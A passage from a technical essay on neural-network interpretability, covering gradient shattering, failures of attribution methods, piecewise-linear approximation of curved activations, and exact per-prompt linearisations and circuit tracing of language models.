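Suppose that two inputs each turn on half the neurons in every layer, independently of each other, so that a quarter are on for both. Only half of the neurons on for one input are also on for the other, so each layer halves the share of paths in common. After L layers, the correlation between the slopes at the two inputs is 1/2ᴸ. A residual connection adds a route that skips the layer and is open for every input. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the slope by 1 + 1 = 2 and the part shared by both inputs by 1 + ½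 = 3/2, so it multiplies the correlation by 3/4 instead of 1/2.

| Layers | Correlation without residual connections | Correlation with them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Residual connections alone only slow the exponential decay. Adding batch normalisation and multiplying each layer's contribution by a factor β changes the decay to roughly 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of about 0.1 when β is 1 and 0.7 when β is 0.1.

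The coin-flip assumption holds on average in networks with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, the share of neurons that are on for both inputs rises with depth, so halving at every layer overstates the loss. The assumption describes typical pairs of inputs, but two inputs in the same region have identical slopes at any depth.

The analysis also covers networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and left open how it affects training. If a trained network's local formulas were this unrelated, it would be awkward to explain one input at a time, because each explanation would be correct but wouldn't help predict the next.

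### Clearer pictures of the wrong thing

For an image classifier, the gradient often looks like random speckle. Many attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributes to an output, replace the gradient with a different rule for passing credit backwards. One widely used rule, the z⁺ rule, starts with the score for one output. It passes each neuron's credit to the neurons feeding it, in proportion to their positive contributions, and ignores negative contributions.

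Every backward step then multiplies the credits by a matrix with no negative entries, whose columns each add up to 1. Suppose that for a layer of two neurons this matrix is

[0.7  0.4]
[0.3  0.6]

and that several layers in a row have the same one. To explain "cat" we put all the credit on the first neuron, and to explain "dog" we put it all on the second.

| Layers passed | Credit when explaining "cat" | Credit when explaining "dog" |
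|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |
| 8 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.571, 0.429 |

After eight layers the two explanations agree to three decimal places. Each column of the product is a weighted average of the previous columns, so the columns keep moving closer together. A matrix whose columns all point in the same direction has rank one and maps every starting vector to that direction. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If we change the 0.4 to −0.4, the two credit vectors are still about 99 degrees apart after four layers.

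Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that products of non-negative matrices converge to rank one under the mild conditions that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. They then tested attribution rules on 200 photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers with 16 and 50 layers. They passed pairs of random credit vectors down from the top layer and measured the cosine similarity of the results at lower layers, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules. In a network of only six layers, it exceeded 0.999999 with the z⁺ rule.

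The z⁺ rule gave almost the same picture for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Randomising the last layers completely changes the network's answers, but it left the pictures from the collapsing rules nearly unchanged. The collapse also happened in ResNet-50, which has residual connections, so those connections did not prevent it.

One modified rule, DeepLIFT, did not collapse. It lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, it collapsed too. The plain gradient also avoided this failure, so the problem is limited to modified rules and does not affect the exact local map.

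Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that the pictures look so convincing because removing negative terms pulls the result towards the input image. They prove that in a random network with one very wide hidden layer, rules that do this approximately reconstruct the input. They therefore treat the pictures as showing the input information a network uses, rather than as scores. But a network with random weights has learned nothing and still produces a recognisable outline, so a sharp picture is poor evidence of what a network learned in training.

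### Two opposite behaviours, one score

Other attribution methods look beyond the immediate neighbourhood by comparing the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or a sample of the training data. Two of the best known are SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of other features, and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Both satisfy two conditions:

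- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

These seemingly sensible requirements can force a feature to have the same score in two models where its local effects are opposite. Suppose two models each have one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.3 at x = 0.8, then continues upwards with slope 1. The second model's output rises from 0 to 0.7 at x = 0.8, then falls with slope −1. Both output 0.5 at x = 1, so completeness forces both scores to be 0.5, even though raising x slightly increases the first output and decreases the second.

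Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen in general. Fix an input, a feature, a window around that feature's value, and two behaviours that someone wants to tell apart inside the window, such as rising and falling. Suppose they decide between them using only the scores from a complete and linear method. Then, in the worst case over possible models,

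specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the rate at which the decision rule detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it rules that behaviour out when it is absent. A coin toss achieves the same trade-off between the two. The proof shows that for any behaviour inside the window and any score, some model has both, because the model can bend outside the window to produce that score.

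The theorem requires a baseline that reaches outside the window and a family of models flexible enough to make those bends. Two linear pieces outside the window are enough. ReLU networks of modest size are flexible enough, so this limit already applies to shallow networks.

A worst-case result doesn't show whether trained networks behave that badly in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested, among other things, how well explanation methods predicted whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. This may be partly because there was little effect to detect, since the image tests changed one pixel at a time,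 and with smaller changes the output sometimes didn't move at all within the computer's precision.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) dismisses the theorem as unsurprising, arguing that nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a model with many linear pieces. But the theorem is more surprising than that suggests, because the two models above have only two pieces each. *Sum-of-Parts* also argues that scoring features individually fails even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

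A better defence is that the scores are meant for a different question. In the example, 0.5 is exactly how much the output differs from its value at the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of this kind to choices that a paper leaves unstated, including the baseline, and to people using a method for questions it was not designed for.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input, and that for larger changes we can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether shifting one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by at least 0.01. By their formula, five random trials are enough to detect the effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features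 that change together. For ten features, they estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

### Averaging, architecture and training

SmoothGrad makes a gradient explanation less local by averaging the gradients at many slightly perturbed copies of the input. This average is the exact gradient of a blurred network, whose output at each point is the average of the original network's outputs nearby. The blurred network can be more useful to explain, but it is a different function from the original. For example, the ten-layer sawtooth has slope 1,024 on half of its pieces and −1,024 on the other half, so blurring over many teeth gives a slope near zero. That matches the sawtooth's overall trend but not its slope at any individual input.

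Averaging works best when nearby gradients share a direction. If they are uncorrelated, the size of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of gradients, N, grows. In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, SmoothGrad, like the plain gradient, beat chance on some tabular datasets but stayed close to chance on images.

Changing the architecture can keep the gradients aligned. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed a variant of the residual network in which each layer's share of the signal shrinks as the number of layers grows. The correlation between gradients then levels off at about 0.61 as depth grows, but each layer does little more than copy its input.

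They also tried setting the starting weights so that positive and negative halves cancel the bends and the whole network begins as one linear formula. Networks of up to 198 layers that started this way, without any residual connections, learned to classify small photographs about as well as residual networks did. Ordinary ReLU networks got steadily worse with depth, and the deepest fell below the 40% accuracy of a linear classifier. The result supports the idea that shattering interferes with training, but it doesn't show how similar the local formulas are after training, because the network stops being linear as soon as its weights change.

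Training can also aim directly for wider regions by keeping pre-activations away from zero at realistic inputs or making their slopes gentler, as the distance formula implies. Chu and colleagues instead got wider regions by requiring the weights to be sparse and non-negative. The number of activation patterns on the boots and bags fell from 78 to 3. On the harder coats and pullovers it fell only from 23 to 18, but one region contained 98% of the training images, so a single formula described the network's behavior on almost all of them. Test accuracy was 86.7% with the constraint, 86.8% without it, and 83.9% for logistic regression. Those networks had ten hidden neurons, far too few to tell whether the same constraint would keep regions wide in a deep network.

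## What is lost when activation functions are replaced by straight segments or a single line?

ReLU networks have exact linear formulas because ReLU consists of straight lines. Many networks use curved activation functions. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. GELU, which is common in language models, is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of z. It looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Networks built from these functions generally have no linear regions. Segment approximation creates linear regions by replacing each curve with a few straight segments, which introduces a small error in every neuron.

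### The error in one neuron

Suppose we mark points on the curve at intervals of h and join neighbouring points with straight segments. The gap between the activation function σ and a segment is then at most

h² · max|σ″| / 8,

where the second derivative σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The 8 comes from the parabola, the curve with constant bend M. At a distance t along the segment, a parabola is M·t(h − t)/2 away from it, which is largest in the middle, at Mh²/8.

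For tanh, max|σ″| is about 0.77, so segments of length 0.25 give an error of at most 0.006. At the same length, the error bound is about 0.006 for GELU and 0.0008 for sigmoid, which curves less. Halving the segment length cuts the error to a quarter. Beyond z = ±3, tanh is within 0.005 of its limits, so 24 segments and two flat ends cover every input.

Slopes are harder to match than values. A segment's slope can differ from the curve's by up to h·max|σ″|/2, which is about 0.1 for tanh with h = 0.25, and halving h only halves this error. These errors matter for explanations based on the local linear map, because that map is a product of slopes.

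### Twenty layers of small errors

Let δ be the largest error that the segments in one layer add, and let the gain g be the most by which a layer can enlarge a difference in its input. The first layer's output is off by at most δ. The second layer can turn this into gδ and adds its own δ, and so on. After L layers the error is at most

δ(1 + g + g² + … + gᴸ⁻¹) = δ(gᴸ − 1)/(g − 1),

or simply δL if g is 1. For 20 layers and δ = 0.006:

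| Gain per layer | Bound as a multiple of δ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | about 6,650 | 40 |

The bound stays below 10δ at any depth when the gain is 0.9, but with a gain of 1.5 it grows with depth and becomes useless once it exceeds 2, because two tanh outputs can never differ by more than that.

Real errors are often far below the bound, mainly because errors cancel. Suppose a neuron has 100 incoming weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. In the worst case, all the weighted errors have the same sign, and the gain is the sum of the weights' absolute values, about 8. If the errors are independent, their weighted sum is typically only about as large as one of them, so the gain is about 1. Tanh then shrinks the error further, since its slope is 1 only at zero and is 0.42 at z = ±1. However, the errors inside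 a trained network may not be independent, and a certified bound must hold for every input, including any for which the errors don't cancel.

### Putting the segments where the activations are

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020) used straight segments to measure how complicated a trained network is in *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*. Their linear approximation neural network, or LANN, keeps the original's layers, weights and biases but replaces each neuron's activation function with its own set of segments. They preferred this to training a second network to imitate the first, since the imitation might match the original only on the training data. Because LANN keeps every neuron, we can also switch off the same neuron in both networks and compare the results.

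Each neuron starts with a single line, the tangent to its activation function at zero. For tanh, this line is output = z, where z is the function's input. It is off by less than 0.04 when z is between −0.5 and 0.5, but by more than 1 at z = 2, so whether the neuron needs a second line depends on the values it receives. Hu and colleagues recorded each neuron's outputs on the training data, smoothed them into a distribution, and weighted the error at each point by how often the neuron operates near that point.

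To place the next tangent, the algorithm tries 200 evenly spaced points in the function's output range and picks the one that reduces the neuron's average error most. It adds tangents in batches to the neurons that gain most from them. It stops when the average difference between the two networks' outputs on the training data falls to a chosen tolerance, λ.

Hu and colleagues also derived a version of the layer-by-layer bound that uses average slopes instead of the steepest ones. It assumes that a layer's activations are independent of the incoming errors, and it still ignores cancellation between weights of opposite sign. In their trained three-layer networks, the later layers amplified errors from early neurons more than errors from late ones. But late neurons receive inputs that are already distorted, so the algorithm treats errors in all layers as equally important. Hu later reported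 in a thesis, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks from the Perspective of Piecewise Linear Property* (2021), that the number of segments was almost the same in every layer.

Hu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and tested networks with three or six hidden layers. For a tanh network with three layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST, the average error was 0.0999 on the training images and 0.0988 on test images. For six layers of 200 neurons, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it was 0.0973 and 0.0970. The approximation therefore also held on images not used to build it. They did not test networks deeper than six layers, which is shallow by modern standards.

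Their complexity measure is the logarithm of an upper bound on the number of linear regions. A neuron with k segments has k − 1 bends, each of which can contribute a boundary. For d inputs, the measure is

C = d · Σ log(1 + total number of bends in the layer),

where the sum runs over the layers. C rose during training, and six layers of 100 neurons scored much higher than three layers of 200. Much of that last difference is built into the formula. If every neuron has 11 segments and there are 784 inputs, C is about 32,500 for the six-layer network and 17,900 for the three-layer one, whatever the networks have learned.

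On the two-moons problem, Hu and colleagues also counted the regions directly, for one network trained normally and four trained with methods meant to prevent overfitting:

| Training method | Complexity C | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.17 | 45,772 |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 26.55 | 545 |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 25.78 | 382 |
| L1 penalty adjusted for each neuron | 25.11 | 356 |
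| Pruning the most nonlinear neurons | 25.02 | 182 |

If the logarithms are natural, a score of 31.17 corresponds to an upper bound of about 3 × 10¹³ regions, hundreds of millions of times the real count. The measure still ranked all five networks correctly. So C seems useful for comparing networks of the same shape, but I wouldn't use it to compare networks of different depths. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues caution more generally that the density of linear regions may not reflect how nonlinear a trained network effectively is.

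Hu's thesis also used LANNs to explain individual predictions. Once the activation functions are segments, OpenBox can compute the local linear map exactly as it does for ReLU. At a tolerance of 0.02, images of the slopes looked much like the plain gradient. As the tolerance rose to 0.2, they became smoother and followed the outlines of the digits and coats more closely. Hu attributes this to larger regions, whose formulas capture features that many inputs share. That may be right, but the smoothest images also describe the approximation furthest from the original network.

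### One line per neuron

The crudest segment approximation replaces each neuron's activation function with one line, chosen to minimise the average squared error over the inputs the function receives. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation z is a standard Gaussian, the line is z/2 + 0.399, where the slope of 1/2 is the average of z·ReLU(z). The ReLU output has variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341 and the line has variance 1/4, so the line accounts for 0.25/0.341, or 73%, of the output's variance.

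In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived the best linear and quadratic approximations to a whole network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. They used Stein's lemma, which implies that the slope of the best line equals the average slope of the activation function. For ReLU, this is the fraction of inputs that turn the neuron on.

The three-neuron tent shows why good lines for single neurons may not add up to a good line for the network. With a standard Gaussian input, the best lines for its neurons have slopes 0.84, 0.5 and 0.16, and capture 94%, 73% and 37% of the neurons' variances. The tent weights its neurons by 1, −2 and 1, so the slopes add up to 0.84 − 1 + 0.16 = 0. The best line for the whole tent is therefore flat and captures none of its variation.

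Trained networks can be much closer to linear than the tent is. Belrose and Rigg fitted their formulas to a one-layer network at different stages of training on MNIST. The linear formula's unexplained variance began to rise sharply after 500 to 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic formula's fit barely changed. The quadratic still explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training.

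They also tested the linear formula, which depends on ten directions in the space of images, by removing those directions from every test image. Removing the four most important lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. The linear formula therefore captures features that the network relies on.

Quadratic formulas become unwieldy when layers are stacked because the degree doubles with each layer, reaching 1,024 after ten. *NN2Poly* (2021) describes a method that carries polynomials through a trained deep network, with one for each neuron's input and another for its output. Any such method has to discard high-degree terms to stay manageable in a deep network.

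### A stack of lines is one line

If a single line replaces each neuron's activation function, the whole network reduces to one matrix and one list of constants because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, a composition of affine maps is also affine. A 50-layer network then has the same form of description as a one-layer network, and that description doesn't show how deep the original network was. Anything that only a deep network can compute must therefore depend on the part of the activation functions that the lines leave out.

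For a wide random ReLU network, we can work out how large that part is. Suppose that the network has no biases, that its weights have the usual variance of 2 divided by the width, and that its inputs have many coordinates and equal length. If the correlation between two inputs (the cosine of the angle between them) is ρ, then the correlation between their activations after one layer is

κ(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

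*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) traces this formula to Cho and Saul (2009) and Daniely and colleagues (2016). The formula's slope is κ′(ρ) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which is twice the probability that a neuron is on for both inputs.

After L layers, the correlation between the two outputs is κ applied L times to ρ. We can write this as a power series, c₀ + c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + …. The term c₀ comes from the part of the output that is the same for every input, c₁ρ from the part that is linear in the input, and the remaining terms from curved parts. Hermite expansions separate a single activation function in a similar way. At ρ = 1 the terms add up to 1, so the part of the output that varies has size 1 − c₀. The best linear formula captures a share c₁/(1 − c₀) of it.

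Applying κ repeatedly, starting from ρ₀ = 0, gives ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on up to ρ_L, which is c₀. By the chain rule, c₁ is the product of the slopes κ′(ρ₀), …, κ′(ρ_{L−1}). With one layer, c₀ = 1/π = 0.318 and c₁ = 1/2, so the share c₁/(1 − c₀) is 0.5/0.682 = 73%, the same as for a single neuron. The second layer has slope 0.603, which gives c₁ = 0.302 and c₀ = 0.494, so the share falls to 0.302/0.506 = 60%.

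| Layers | Constant part, ρ_L | Product of slopes | Share of variance one linear formula captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.302 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.200 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.105 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.034 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.008 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.0001 | 4% |

At large depth L, the product of slopes shrinks like 1/L³ and the varying part of the output like 1/L², so the line's share of that variation falls roughly as 1/L. In the limit of large width, composing the best line for each neuron gives the same formula as fitting one line to the whole network, so fitting layer by layer doesn't help.

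The second column shows that the output also varies less with the input as depth grows. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) describes how a deep random ReLU network approaches a constant function, giving nearly the same output for every input. With 20 layers, the constant makes up about 95% of the output's average squared size, and a linear formula captures 16% of the remaining 5%. Together they account for nearly 96% of the total, but they miss 84% of the variation, which is the part that describes how the output depends on the input.

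The loss depends heavily on the activation function. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor a instead of setting them to zero. *Richer priors for infinitely wide multi-layer perceptrons* (2019) gives its correlation formula, and for a = 0.5 the new correlation is one fifth of κ(ρ) plus four fifths of ρ. Repeating the calculation with this formula shows that a single linear formula captures about 84% of the variance after five layers, compared with 40% for ordinary ReLU.

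### Straightening layers of trained networks

These percentages are averages over random weights, and training changes the weights. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) tests linear replacements in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model with 24 layers. Each layer contains a block of GELU neurons with a residual connection around it. Balogh fitted the best linear map to each block, substituted it for the block, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. The rest of the model, including its other nonlinear parts, stayed the same.

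Replacing any one block in layers 2 to 15 with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.6–2.5%. Replacing the last block raised it by 12.3%, and replacing the first was catastrophic. Replacing twelve middle blocks at once raised perplexity by 246%, whereas compounding the individual increases would have given at most about 35%. A likely reason is that each linear map suits the inputs that the intact model produces, and replacing earlier blocks changes those inputs.

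Balogh also replaced the blocks one at a time, briefly retraining the rest of the model after each step, and could replace five blocks with no loss in performance. But retraining alone can improve a model. In a later test with a larger training budget, it lowered the perplexity of the unmodified model by 14.8%. The result shows that a model can perform well with fewer nonlinear blocks, but it is weaker evidence about how the original model used them.

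Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff, in *Nonlinear Advantage*, found something similar in image classifiers and translation models. They could make many units linear after training and keep performance high, but removing nonlinearity early in training hurt performance much more. So a network may need more nonlinear units to learn a function than to compute it after training.

How close a neuron is to linear also depends on its inputs. A ReLU that receives only positive numbers is exactly linear. In *From Alexnet to Transformers*, Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023) scored the activation functions of well-known image classifiers on 50,000 photographs, with 1 meaning that a function acts linearly on the values it receives. Until 2020, leading designs tended to become more linear over time while also becoming more accurate. Vision transformers, which adapt the architecture of language models to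 images, then reversed the trend toward linearity. Bouniot and colleagues also trained the same 20-layer network with and without residual connections, and a distinct group of nearly linear activation functions developed only in the network with residual connections.

Their score is not interchangeable with the share of variance that a line captures. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.48 in one family of networks to 0.85 in another, so anyone who calls a layer "nearly linear" has to specify the measure.

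It is also unclear which layers tend to be linear. Pinson (2024), in *Exploring the Development of Complexity over Depth and Time*, found that some layers start out effectively linear and that nonlinearity then spreads from the deepest layers towards the input. By contrast, *dynActivation* (2026) reports that in a 50-layer digit classifier that could adjust its activation functions during training, the early layers stayed nonlinear while the middle and deep layers became almost linear. The architectures differ too much for these results to settle the question.

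### What deep linear networks teach about depth

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no activation functions. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but its depth changes how it learns.

The smallest example has one input and two weights, and computes a·b·x. Suppose the correct answer is s·x. Training by gradient descent in very small steps changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start out equal, their product w = ab changes at the rate

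2w(s − w).

With a single weight, the rate would be s − w. The extra factor of w makes learning slow at first, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. If w starts at 0.001, it takes about 3.5 units of time to get halfway to s = 1, and about 11 to get halfway to s = 0.25. A single weight takes about 0.7 in both cases, so a one-layer network learns all patterns at the same pace. The two-layer network learns strong patterns before weak ones.

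In this example, the difference a² − b² never changes during training, so the starting weights have a lasting effect on the relative sizes of the layers' weights. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) calls a quantity of this kind the layer imbalance, and proves that it also stays constant in a simple two-layer model with a nonlinear activation function. The proof requires the activation function to give different outputs for different inputs, which rules out ReLU.

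Some of these lessons seem to carry over to larger networks. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) compares a nonlinear network with a hybrid whose later layers are linear. In both, the first few layers already make the classes almost linearly separable. The later layers compress each image's representation into fewer dimensions and move the classes further apart, and linear layers do this in much the same way as nonlinear ones.

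*Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) compares linear and ReLU versions of a six-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. Both learned the statistical structure of the data in ordered stages and, by the paper's measure, eventually learned the same amount of it. The ReLU network, which also had extra pooling layers, still reached a lower error, so its advantage must have come from something beyond the structure that the linear network could learn.

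## Can linear formulas explain language models with many layers?

Language models have dozens of layers, and several of their parts are not piecewise linear. We can still write a model's output for any single prompt as an exact linear formula in its input. But the formula holds only for that prompt, and its accuracy there is weaker evidence than it seems that the formula explains the model.

### The curved parts of a transformer

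A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. In a transformer, each embedding starts a running sum, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a layer as

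ĥ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = ĥ + MLP(Norm(ĥ)),

where h is the stream entering the layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text, while the MLP is a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token.

The additions and matrix multiplications are linear, but attention is not. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. To get the weights, it scores how well the positions match and applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights add up to 1. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the input, so attention multiplies functions of the input together.

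Normalisation divides the stream by its typical size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides by the square root of the average squared entry, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). A linear function would double its output when its input doubles, so RMSNorm is not linear.

The MLPs in recent models use smooth activation functions such as Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z), which multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) splits a transformer's internal values into sums of terms. It treats the activation function as the only obstacle to a complete linear decomposition, because the other nonlinear steps only rescale vectors.

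### Freezing everything except the signal

Each of these operations has the form A(x)·x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input x. If we run a prompt, record all the factors and hold them fixed, the remaining computation is linear.

For Swish at z = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881, so the frozen formula is 0.881z. For normalisation at (3, 4), it is "divide by 3.54". For attention, take two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Let the second token attend to both, with scores x₂x₁ = 2 and x₂x₂ = 4. Softmax gives weights of 0.119 and 0.881, so the output is

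0.119x₁ + 0.881x₂ = 1.881.

With the weights frozen, the first token contributes 0.119 and the second 1.762.

Once every layer is linear, so is the whole stack. For k tokens it reads

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k,

where y is the final vector from which the model scores the next token, and each J is a matrix. There is no constant term as long as the model's layers have no biases, which is true of many open models. The masked matrix product for ReLU networks is the special case in which every frozen factor is 0 or 1.

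*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) computed these matrices for the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, up to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The software treats the frozen factors as constants while it computes the gradient. In double precision, the formula reproduced the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of computer arithmetic. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input gave a result far from the output.

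In a ReLU network, each factor stays at 0 or 1 throughout a region, so the formula has the right slope as well as the right value. A sigmoid factor changes whenever z does. At z = −2 the factor is 0.119. The formula holds it fixed and so rises as z increases, but Swish itself falls there, with a slope of −0.091. A formula can therefore be exact at a prompt and still predict the wrong direction of change when the input shifts slightly. Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear instead of piecewise linear, and warns that the matrices will be extremely different a short distance away.

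Golden responds that text supplies only the embeddings of real tokens, so the space between them matters less. That is reasonable, but the smallest possible change to the input is then replacing one token with another, and the formula fails for that change too. If x₁ in the attention example rises from 1 to 3, the scores become 6 and 4 and the two weights swap. The true output rises by 1, while the frozen formula predicts a rise of 0.24.

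### Why a perfect reconstruction proves little

Many different matrices reproduce a single output exactly. For example, if a token x has output y, multiplying the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² by x gives y. This matrix contains only the input and the answer, so it explains the output no better than writing down "0.369" explains the tent's average.

Golden's matrices have a better claim to be explanations because they come from the model's own weights. We can split them by layer, or separate attention from the MLPs, and each part still reproduces the corresponding part of the computation. They are also simple in that they have a low stable rank, which measures roughly how many directions a matrix stretches strongly. Stable rank is the sum of the squared stretches divided by the largest squared stretch, and it equals 1 when the matrix responds to only one input direction. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix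 for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, where each matrix has 3,072 rows. The stable rank of the map from the input to each successive layer fell steadily with depth.

A few directions can therefore summarise a matrix with millions of entries, and Golden translated these directions back into tokens. Llama 3.2 3B continued "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The leading output directions corresponded to candidates such as "most" and "first", and the leading input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, concepts were clearly recognisable by layer 25, but the tokens from early layers were unintelligible.

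Golden also tested whether a matrix from one prompt is meaningful when applied to another. Applying the matrix from "The Golden Gate" to the prompt "Here is a painting of the" partway through Qwen 3 8B made the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge. This pilot used only a handful of examples. A matrix that just stores an answer y, such as yxᵀ, might also pass this test, since multiplying it by almost any new input gives a multiple of y.

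The linear formulas are also long. For an eight-token prompt, the formula for Llama 3.2 3B contains eight matrices of 3,072 by 3,072, or about 75 million numbers. The formulas for forty such prompts would contain about as many numbers as the model has weights.

### Breaking the formula into features

Anthropic's circuit tracing method also freezes attention and normalisation, but it splits the MLPs' computation into parts that people can try to label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs in a small 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million units, called features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

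The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. To account for one prompt exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term, equal to what the transcoder missed, to each MLP's reconstructed output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the result behaves identically to the original model only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

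In this corrected model, the input to each feature is a plain sum. If an earlier feature has activation 2 and its connection to a later one has weight 0.3, it contributes 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as a network of nodes and arrows, called an attribution graph, then remove the unimportant parts. Removing about nine-tenths of the nodes reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people group similar features by hand.

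*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

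The second experiment is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because it changes the answer in a specific way the graph predicts. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the successes. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

A more systematic test gave more mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. Part of that agreement was guaranteed by the experiment, which held attention fixed and set the MLP outputs over a short range of layers to values calculated in advance. Direct effects within that range have to match the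 graph. Effects on the model's final answer are better evidence because the setup doesn't force them to match.

Later work applies the same method to other questions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces a model that handles images as well as text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains why a concept becomes detectable inside a model instead of why a token becomes likely. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what changed between a base model and a version trained to reason. These extensions make the graphs more useful, but they still linearise the model for one prompt at a time.

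### How small errors build up

The error terms hide how well the transcoders work on their own. When Ameisen and colleagues removed these terms and allowed attention to change, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

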